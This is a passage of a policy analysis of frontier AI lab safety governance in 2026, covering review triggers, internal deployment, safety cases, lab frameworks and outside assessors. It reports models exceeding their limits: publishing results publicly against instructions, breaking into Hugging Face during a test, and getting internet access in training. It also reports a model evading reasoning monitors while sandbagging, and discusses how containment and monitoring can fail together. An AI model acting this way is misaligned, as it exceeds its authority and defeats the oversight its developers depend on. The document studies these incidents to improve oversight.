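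A broad trigger is more practical when software does most of the checking. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI requires every research job that runs a model as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, and that a central system checks the job's authorization each time it requests output from a model. People can then concentrate on whether the safety case is sound, though they still need to check that jobs match its description.

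Narrow triggers are most likely to fail when a model improves gradually. For example, a charter might require a review when an update raises a cyber score by at least 10 percentage points over the previous version. Five updates that each add 8 points would raise the score by 40 points without triggering a review. If staff instead compared each update with the last version that had a full review, the second update would trigger one because the score would have risen by 16 points.

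Anthropic's 2024 policy had a cumulative trigger of this kind. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. If each update raised it by 30%, the sixth update would bring the total increase past fourfold, since 1.3^6 is about 4.8. The current policy relies on the regular Risk Report and on Anthropic's judgement of what is "significantly more capable".

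A lab can estimate how much its triggers miss by fully reviewing a random sample of the updates that didn't set one off. If reviewers examine 20 such updates and find none that needed a review, the true share could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 updates and no misses, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

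## Review during training and before staff use

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical two days before releasing it. Staff had already spent weeks training the model, testing it and giving it tools, so a review tied only to the release would have come after much of the danger. The period of internal use before release can be much longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it, as Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026).

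How early a review must happen depends on the threat model. A review before release is early enough to address the risk of a novice getting help with a known pathogen, if only trusted staff can use the model until then. A model that can break into computers needs only tools and a network connection, and it may get both during a test. A model that speeds up AI research has most of its effect inside the lab. Employees could also misuse a model, or outsiders could steal it, long before anyone plans a launch.

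### Two warnings before Astra

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the rules for models inside the lab varied by subject. A model rated High in biology needed security controls during development, but safeguards against misuse only before external release. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needed safeguards against its own misbehavior for "large-scale internal deployment". A High rating in AI self-improvement required only the security controls, although a lab's own staff are most likely to use that capability. The rules on misbehavior applied to deployment, so they didn't clearly cover testing.

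The first warning came when OpenAI staff began limited use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods, the same model that disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in one case the model published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only in the company's internal chat. The leak did little harm, but other people had copied the model's method before OpenAI took the post down.

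OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behavior. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because a series of acceptable-looking steps can add up to something unacceptable. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July.

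OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a lab should begin staff use on a small scale and be ready to stop it. That seems right, and a charter can easily require it. But this approach works only if the early users can't do much damage, and the next incident happened in a test, before any staff deployment.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a day later. Based on later testing, the company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it, but OpenAI had reduced those safeguards for its own test. Its internal monitoring also focused on staff deployments and the largest training runs, and OpenAI acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed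 cases in which models accessed real organizations' systems during evaluations.

### Did the Critical rule work as written?

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it.

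OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI made a series of partial pauses rather than halting development entirely. The table includes a later pause, in September, described in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The table also mentions reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did.

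| When, in 2026 | What stopped | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to the long-running model | Limited access returned after new tests and monitoring |
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | Jobs resumed one at a time |
| Two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
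| From 7 August | Astra work that didn't meet the new security requirements | Astra work that did |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 11 days from 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Training without live internet access |

According to OpenAI's post of 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations already met the requirements, while "a significant number" of jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work moved first. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* was less specific and gave the impression that all Astra work had stopped.

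Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on when Astra reached Critical and when OpenAI specified the standard. On the most lenient reading, the duty to halt began with the formal determination on 1 September, when OpenAI already had its safeguards in place. On a stricter reading, the duty began when Astra became capable enough to count as Critical, even if OpenAI had not yet made a determination. Astra may have been that capable from the first worrying tests, in which case OpenAI should have stopped developing it on 7 August unless it had already specified the standard.

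The framework requires OpenAI to *specify* a standard, without requiring it to publish one, so outsiders can't fully settle this. What OpenAI published came in pieces:

- On 18 August, it described stronger isolation for research jobs and wider monitoring, which it had "defined and started implementing".
- On 1 September, it set out what safeguards at Astra's level must do. They must robustly prevent attackers from using the model for the kinds of attack the threshold describes, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.
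- On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report.

The requirements of 1 September are the closest thing to a published Critical standard. OpenAI released them on the same day as the determination, four days after the largest training run had restarted. They include no pass marks, so readers can't tell from them how well the safeguards on the next Critical model would have to perform.

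The early warning worked well. Within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, OpenAI had told the public and begun pausing insecure work. The halt requirement, the strictest in the framework, had no visible effect of its own. OpenAI controlled the date of the determination, so it could finish the safeguards first, and by the time it made the determination there was nothing left to halt. That order of events may have been perfectly safe.

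A complete halt would have been a mistake too, because staff had to keep running Astra to find out how dangerous it was. A better clause would take effect when a lab can't rule out the capability, and would list the work that may continue, such as safety testing in a secure environment. The lab would also write the standard before it had a model that required it, as OpenAI had intended.

OpenAI deserves some credit for making the finding, because a lab that wanted to avoid the label could have used the test results to argue that the model was only High. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra without giving it hints. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the test version lacked some of the real product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, saw no successful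 attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges.

### A review before each stage

The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November don't depend on a Critical finding. They come between three stages of development.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff who train and test it | An isolated environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
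| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | The internet, internal chat, code and infrastructure | The model's own alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Whatever a user or product connects it to | The same, plus safeguards against misuse |

Here *alignment* means how reliably the model does what people intend and stays within its authority. During training, a lab doesn't yet know how well aligned the model is, so it relies on containing it. Once employees use the model for real work, the lab has to remove much of that containment, because a coding assistant, for example, needs access to the code.

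A model deserves as rigorous a review before internal deployment as before release. Release will expose it to more malicious users, but employees give it access to the lab's own code, and possibly to the systems that train and monitor its successors. A mistake during internal use could therefore weaken every later review.

Astra went through an early version of this process. It had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypted the saved copies of the model and continued the monitoring it had begun in August.

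One of the more useful tests replays work that employees have already done. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation and found about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It later ran the same test on a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, which received 42 serious flags on 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is probably real, though it comes from a small number of cases. At GPT-6 Sol's rate, a million staff tasks would still produce more than 800 serious flags, so the lab would need people to deal with them.

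A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 8.83% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original work by several models. To check whether this explained the improvement in GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI excluded every task where any of the models had expressed suspicion, and the reduction in serious flags stayed about the same. This suggests that suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, but the check can't account for suspicions a model doesn't write down.

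Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to sandbag, meaning to deliberately underperform, on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. The models were following instructions, so this doesn't show that Astra would sandbag on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. Such a model could distort the tests that the reviews depend on, including those that put Astra below High in AI self-improvement, the category most relevant to internal use.

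The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and couldn't finish testing the model as an agent. An outside check that starts during internal deployment would have weeks longer than one that starts close to launch.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular step is safe enough to take. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long used them. On 28 September, during the 11-day pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices, and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new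 level of capability can bring unpredicted behavior. At the time, it was still writing the framework to formalize the practice.

Unlike a threshold, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Under a threshold, training continues until somebody finds that the model is too dangerous, whereas a safety case has to be made before the run starts. It also has to name the claims it relies on, so staff know what to recheck when something goes wrong. The September pause began because a research model in training had got limited access to the internet. That access disproved a main claim of any argument for the run that relied on complete isolation, whatever the model's scores were.

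The weak point in a safety case is usually the assumption that protections fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that containment fails in one training run out of 100 and monitoring misses one failure in 10. If the two are unrelated, an escape goes unnoticed in one run out of 1,000. But the models that get past containment may also be the best at avoiding notice. If monitoring misses half of their escapes, the figure is one in 200. Astra's results suggest that a safety case should include tests of the protections together against the same capable model.

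Outside assessors have begun to examine claims like these. The agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four organizations concentrate at first on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
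- Strong tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish findings from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of assessors but points out that these agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

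### Anthropic's reports on internal models

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable, which the report calls Model 2, was available only to people inside the company. Anthropic considered it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, though weaker in some areas. The report analyzes Model 2's risks even though the model might never be released.

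Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analyzing a riskier internal model applies when staff are already using the model, so it keeps the public informed without requiring a review before they start. OpenAI's process requires the review before staff use, but OpenAI hasn't promised to publish each one. A charter could include both a review before staff get access and a published summary soon afterwards.

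The reports can be frank. In an earlier one, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to improve protections faster to keep the risk low. An internal Stress-Testing Team received the text that Anthropic removed from the public version. thezvi, who had been skeptical of the reports, found that the August one disclosed much that Anthropic could have withheld, some of it alarming.

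The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave contractors access to its models so that they could rate and improve the answers. From May 2025, Anthropic's public models had filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, but those filters did not run on the contractors' traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors produced around 133 million exchanges, and in most of them they could ask whatever they liked.

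The Risk Report says that many of the outside vendors that had vetted the contractors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging of flagged messages, so a reviewer looking for misuse would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

The argument that internal use needs fewer protections against misuse depends on the users being a small group whom the lab knows and can hold responsible. It doesn't apply to fifty thousand strangers, even if the software classifies them as internal. A charter should therefore base its reviews on access rather than on the labels "internal" and "external". It would require a new review whenever a model gets a new group of users, a new tool or connection, or permission to work longer without supervision, and whenever somebody turns off a safeguard.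 Under that rule, the contractors' access would have counted as a deployment in May 2025.

### What the law requires for internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

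Three months between summaries is long at the current pace of development. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, so both the warning and the release could have fallen between two summaries. The law has more effect through the published framework, because a lab that ignored its own rules for internal use would also be breaking the law.

In the EU, labs can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to prepare a report that covers the model's past and planned uses, such as helping to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If a lab uses a model internally before releasing it, regulators will learn about that use some time after it began. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

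It is less clear whether the AI Act applies to a model that a lab never releases. Pistillo sets out arguments on both sides and treats the question as open. One argument that it applies is that the Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. The Act also covers organizations based in the EU that use AI systems, and some companies elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output.

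However, the Act excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service.

The research exception looks weak for most labs. A model that helps researchers but also drafts contracts for the legal department isn't in service solely for research, and it is debatable whether building the next commercial product counts as scientific research. The exception for development work ends once a system goes into service, so it doesn't resolve the dispute over whether staff use counts as going into service.

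For general-purpose models, the Act's introductory text adds that the duties don't apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes, provided that those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for its successor may well be essential to a product. But a lab could make a respectable case that it isn't, so it is risky for a charter to rely on the AI Act for protection against unreleased models.

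### What labs should disclose

The laws require labs to report on internal use but don't specify what the reports should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what to include. It defines an internally deployed model by its tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, or maintaining the lab's core systems. The definition includes models that the public can also use, which is sensible because a model continues to affect its successors after its public release.

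Their proposed disclosures fall into four groups:

- *Capabilities*: how the model relates to public ones, how it scores on a few tests of AI research, and what share of the lab's internal computing it uses.
- *Usage*: what staff use it for, whether it works unsupervised for minutes or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- *Safety measures*: what protections are in place, and how the lab has tried to defeat them.
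- *Governance*: which uses the lab prohibits, roughly how many employees have access, and what the lab will do if the model behaves in a worrying way.

The proportion of changes that an expert reviews may be the most informative of these. A model that writes nearly all of the code is much less dangerous if competent people check it, and a fall in this proportion would show that human oversight was weakening even if no test score had changed. Labs could raise the figure with superficial reviews, which is presumably why Charnock and colleagues also ask how the reviews are done.

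Labs have reasonable objections. Figures on computing use could reveal that a major training run is under way, and competitors might respond by speeding up their own research. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misbehaving model avoid them. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs publish only summaries, delay some information, and send the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. To limit the workload, labs would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

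They accept that these arrangements can't protect a lab from embarrassment if its practices turn out to be poor. But outside scrutiny also finds faults that the lab can fix. They cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes safeguards and tests for misbehavior in great detail, much of it unflattering. However, its section on internal deployment doesn't report how many employees had access, how long they let the model work alone, or how much of its code anyone reviewed. OpenAI could add those figures without giving attackers useful information.

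## Who can overrule a finding or rewrite the definition

A definition of dual-use capabilities constrains a lab only if the people bound by it can't easily override or change it. Executives who dislike a finding might overrule it, or rewrite the definition so that the finding no longer follows. At most labs, the people who can do this are also responsible for the company's revenue.

### Who advises, who decides and who oversees

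OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on every covered model but has little power of its own. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership (the CEO or someone the CEO designates) appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept a residual risk. It can also decide without the group because, as OpenAI puts it, the group can't "filibuster".

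That clause makes sense when a committee is too slow to stop something dangerous. But it also applies outside emergencies and to decisions that reduce protection. A better version would let leadership restrict a model on its own authority, but require the group's written recommendation before loosening any restriction.

The group also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. The people bound by a definition can therefore rewrite it unless the board intervenes.

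The board's Safety and Security Committee has gained power since OpenAI wrote the framework. In October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring into a for-profit corporation overseen by a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes the concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, in safety and security decisions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require protective measures, up to halting a release.

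The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He reported no pushback.

The committee's independence is more doubtful. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the corporation's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI had not yet named one. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Part-time directors without staff depend on the executives they oversee to tell them about problems. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee heard about the early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

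At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, in force until February 2026, the officer and the CEO decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

Both the board and the Trust must now approve the Risk Report if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the risk other companies already create, as GovAI explains. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

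| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Oversees the charter | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Makes the finding or final decision | CEO or a designated person | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) |
| Can step in | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Board; the Trust for some Risk Reports |
| Changes the charter | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | Board, after consulting the Trust (version 2.2) |

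Google DeepMind's framework doesn't identify the "governance function" that may accept a risk, so outsiders can't make the same comparison.

### When a rival is less careful

Both companies have clauses that relax their duties if competitors don't take similar precautions. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival if it announces the change, overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the rival.

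The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets a low minimum. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, OpenAI's score 9, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. A third lab with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful company would set the minimum for the other two. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

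When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not require a public announcement at that step, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without anyone invoking the marginal-risk clause. A charter should require the same announcement whether or not the clause is invoked.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the revision, and that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk. The allowance for rivals does loosen the policy, but some of the contrast with that earlier statement comes from a change in method. The old levels applied to a model after safeguards, while High and Critical now describe what it can do without them.

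From the start, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed an exception based on rivals' actions. According to GovAI, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

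### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 built that exception into the policy's structure by separating Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry and dropping the commitment to pause. Anthropic's own plans still include the existing safeguards for chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the industry.

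Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company may not reduce the danger, because the risk depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic adds that it had originally counted on a model reaching a threshold to persuade governments and other labs to act, but this didn't happen. Tests often left the company unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made a weak case for asking others to slow down, and governments became more interested in competitiveness. Some of the planned protections also looked impossible for a single company. RAND, a research organization, describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have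 defined its own higher levels loosely enough to comply, but considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy.

The lone-pause argument is strongest for a lab with close and careless rivals. It is weaker for a lab with a clear lead, which could pause for a while and still be ahead. The new policy calls for stronger protections if Anthropic has such a lead. Any lab that thinks it is more careful than the others can also make the argument, and every lab may think so. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 shows that a company can stop briefly without a matching promise from its rivals, but it provides little evidence about a six-month pause.

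Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. It had called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them. A company that had promised to pause would face an outcry if it released a model without adequate protections. A Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable and explains why the company is going ahead anyway probably won't cause the same reaction. Other labs might also weaken their commitments without publishing similar reports. And if it's true that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

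Defenders reply that the footnote always made the promise conditional. They also say that keeping it would have meant either pausing and falling behind or using the exception, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that each model added only a little risk. GovAI first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to prefer it to both alternatives, because GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow. It also notes that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protection and promised to try to match a competitor's more effective measures where the cost is similar.

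The defence is stronger as an explanation of why Anthropic changed the policy than as an answer to the complaint about the promise. An exception in a footnote doesn't excuse a company for letting people believe the promise was unconditional. Anthropic could also have kept the pause as the default and required the board and the Trust to certify that a particular rival had made pausing pointless. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if others did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and adds to them if others do more or if it has a clear lead. The evidence about rivals will often be unclear, so the starting point matters a great deal.

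The rewrite may have made Anthropic more honest in its findings. Under the old rules, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very expensive measures or a pause. In November 2026 it declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met. Under version 3.0, the company's own commitment at that threshold was to pursue the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans that it describes as nonbinding. Such mild consequences make a finding easier to declare, but they also restrain the company less.

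### Correcting a definition or weakening it

Labs have good reasons to revise their definitions, since they learn which tests are misleading and which harms they overlooked. A revision is a *correction* if it makes the definition match the intended harm more closely, and a *weakening* if it lets the lab proceed where the old rule would have stopped it, even though the danger is the same. Readers often can't tell from the text alone which kind a revision is, because a lab can describe either as a clarification.

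Even a small clarification can favor the lab. Anthropic said that its April 2026 clarification of the AI research threshold didn't significantly change the policy's substance. But the threshold could be read as referring to either progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic confirmed the reading that is harder for a model to meet.

Outsiders could better judge a revision if they knew whether the lab made it before a model approached the capability threshold, whether the lab published a reason, and whether anyone outside the company approved the change.

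| Test | OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, April 2025 | Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model came near? | Only just: OpenAI considered itself "on the cusp" of models that could create severe risks | No: two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out a research threshold |
| Reason published? | Yes, briefly | Yes, at length, including what had failed |
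| Outside approval announced? | No | No |

OpenAI's clause looks like a conditional weakening. It permits lower safeguards for an equally capable model because of competition, not because the harm is better understood.

Anthropic's rewrite is more mixed. It corrected the policy by admitting that fixed levels had proved ambiguous, but it also weakened it, though Anthropic explained the change carefully. Anthropic had been struggling to rule out that its models had reached a threshold that would have required an "affirmative case", an argument that it had identified and reduced the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement, and only recommends that the industry make a similar argument.

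The timing test can be unfair, because a lab often discovers what is wrong with a threshold when a model gets close to it. The lab could judge the current model under both the old and new wordings, publish both results, and let the new wording govern only from the next model onward. This would have been useful in May 2026, when Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons and explained the change in a single clause.

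A lab can also weaken its framework by not updating it. OpenAI's framework calls for a review at least once a year and an update before any model reaches Critical. Not For Private Gain points out that the text was 17 months old when OpenAI designated Astra. OpenAI may have reviewed it and decided to change nothing, but it had not made the update it expected to make before a model reached Critical.

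### Employees who object

Staff are usually the first to know that a lab is bending its rules, and both companies have the reporting channels described earlier. Since March 2026, Anthropic has published a version of its channel that lets employees ask informally about a possible violation, so someone unsure how to read a clause can ask before accusing a colleague. Anthropic also has a third party check every year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. OpenAI promises in its framework to investigate reports of noncompliance and correct what it confirms, but doesn't assign an outsider to check.

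A specialized team can object more effectively than a single employee, so the Financial Times's report that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team caused concern. OpenAI denies the closure, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adds that the company had described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

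The dispute is partly about what counts as a team, because OpenAI had begun spreading the work across teams much earlier. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the head of Preparedness had left the role, less than a year after OpenAI reassigned the previous head. A spokesperson said then that several teams shared the preparedness work and that OpenAI had consolidated governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

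The dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to assess. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers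 in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that their letter also says Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company refers to a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and repeats its commitment to outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that the company didn't say whether it had told the three researchers what the further breach was. Most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but they hadn't seen the evidence.

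OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping personnel matters private, and a lab does need to protect its secrets, even from well-meaning people. But whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees who can't tell what the three did wrong are safest saying less to outside evaluators. The board committee could have an independent lawyer examine the case and publish only whether the dismissals followed existing policy. A charter could prevent some of these disputes by including a written list of what staff may share with an approved assessor and naming someone to answer questions about it within a day.

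### Reviewers from outside

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report concerns a "highly capable" model and its public version is significantly redacted. A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The reviewers must have no major conflicts of interest and must see a version with few or no redactions. They would publish an assessment of Anthropic's reasoning.

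The condition about redactions rewards openness, since a lab that publishes nearly everything leaves less for a reviewer to uncover. But a fully disclosed argument can still be unsound, and Anthropic decides whether its own redactions are significant. The Trust's power to request a review partly fixes this.

OpenAI has gone further in letting outsiders into the company, but its November agreements with four organizations fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman pledged. The table draws on thezvi's account and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

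| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; scope of a second assessment still under discussion |
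| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR can set its own priorities within the run, so it may find problems that OpenAI didn't think to look for. METR had proposed a broader survey, including an analysis of internal incidents.

OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because of technical difficulties. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage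 employees who want to report something without a manager knowing.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to additional employees and have a process for getting the company to confirm what they learn informally. These answers are reasonable for a pilot, since labs have secrets worth protecting and a first agreement with a narrow scope can still produce useful findings.

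As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a more basic gap. An assessor could find that the monitoring works well without asking whether the Safety Advisory Group should have classified a model as High. A second assessment planned with Transluce for early 2027 would come closest, since it would look at how test results inform release decisions. A charter should give at least one outsider access to the record of past determinations and permission to publish disagreements.

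Courts can go further because they can compel testimony. The public learned from a trial about the two delays that OpenAI's board committee requested. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The case may bring out internal records that no assessor has seen, but a lawsuit comes after the damage and may take years.

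### Should governments set the levels?

Reviewers can check whether a lab followed its rule, but the lab still chooses the rule. Governments could instead set the hazard levels, as they already do for pathogens, where a scientist can't move a virus into a lower risk group just because another laboratory handles it carelessly.

The strongest reason to have a regulator set a common stopping level is Anthropic's own argument about pausing alone. If every developer had to stop at the same level, a careful company would lose much less by stopping, and clauses about rivals would be mostly unnecessary. A regulator also doesn't profit from a release and can run classified tests that a company can't, such as those involving nuclear weapons.

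OpenAI has partly moved toward this view. On 30 November 2026 it proposed shared thresholds, with developers having to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, so that cautious companies aren't at a commercial disadvantage. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), developers would first have to show that people can monitor a model's behavior well enough. An agreement among labs could reduce the pressure to race, but somebody would still have to decide when a company had reached a threshold, and companies that didn't join could ignore it.

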